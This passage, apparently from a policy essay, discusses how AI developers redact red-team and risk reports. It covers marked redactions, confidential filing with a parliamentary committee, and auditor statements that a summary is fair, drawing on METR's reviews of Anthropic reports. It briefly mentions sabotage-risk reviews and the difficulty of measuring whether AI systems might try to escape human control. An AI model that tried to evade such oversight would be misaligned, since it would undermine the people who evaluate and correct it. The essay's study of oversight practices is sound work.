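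Red-teaming has less of this overlap than most safety research. A result such as "four of 60 campaigns succeeded" doesn't reveal how the company built the model or its safeguards, and neither does the number of tests, the date of a plan or a note that the judge changed halfway through. A description of how a classifier works is more sensitive, and so is the existence of an unreleased model. The developer could withhold those details without withholding the counts. The contract could also set a date after which the evaluator may publish a flaw, whether or not the fix is ready.

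A developer should also get to see a report before publication, because evaluators make mistakes. In its pilot, METR sent companies a draft one week ahead, stated that this was for notice rather than approval, and made minor edits for accuracy and to add information. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Reviewing a draft in this way serves most of the legitimate purposes a right of approval could have.

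### Marked redactions

Developers should at least show where they have removed part of a report. SB 53 requires them to describe the nature of their redactions and the reason for them, as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

Even a marked redaction can hide a lot, as a recent example shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is not a red-teaming question. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, though METR may have been working under older terms. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence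 it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers therefore know that the evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, but they have to take METR's word for the conclusions. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

Even an honest redaction statement doesn't disclose every removal. METR writes that companies in its pilot removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that the report included no warning about these removals. Deciding whether a removal mattered enough to mention was subjective.

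A redaction also marks only what someone wrote and then removed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, all of which it only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A system card with no redactions could similarly omit four out of five tests.

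### Confidential filing

A developer can publish a summary and give the full report to a body that keeps it secret. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report, while the public gets a redacted or summarised version. The EU Code handles Model Reports similarly.

The Commons committee has asked for such an arrangement. Anthropic refused to give it the unredacted METR report, saying the information is commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied on 4 December that these concerns may justify withholding material from publication, but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak the report.

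Confidential filing gives an outside body the original records, but the FDA held its antidepressant files for years before anyone compared them with the journal articles. A filing rule works better if it assigns someone to make the comparison and sets a date for publishing the counts.

### An auditor's statement that the summary is fair

An auditor who has read both the full version and the summary can tell the public whether the summary is fair without revealing what it omits. METR did something like this in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw unredacted material and asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions its review depended on, though it couldn't publish the answers.

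METR's review of a later report found a problem that readers of the public version could not have noticed. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

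The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, but its wording hid how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside reader who had both versions caught this selective wording.

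For a red-team test, an auditor's statement could be short. Suppose the company that sells version B has run five tests and published one:

The auditor compared the company's summary with the logs of all five tests of version B. The summary reports only the test in which no attack succeeded. At least one attack succeeded in each of the other four. The company has withheld the attack methods, but this does not affect the auditor's conclusion.

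This statement would not help an attacker or a competitor, but it would make a customer who had seen only the published test think much worse of the model.

The auditor's access limits how reliable the statement can be. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels and write that auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which isn't yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company chooses to give them.

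Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the deeper objection that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor who calls such a system safe is therefore asking the public to trust a judgment it can't examine. This is a strong argument for publishing the evidence on loss of control. It has less force against an auditor's statement that the published counts match the logs, because another auditor could repeat the count.
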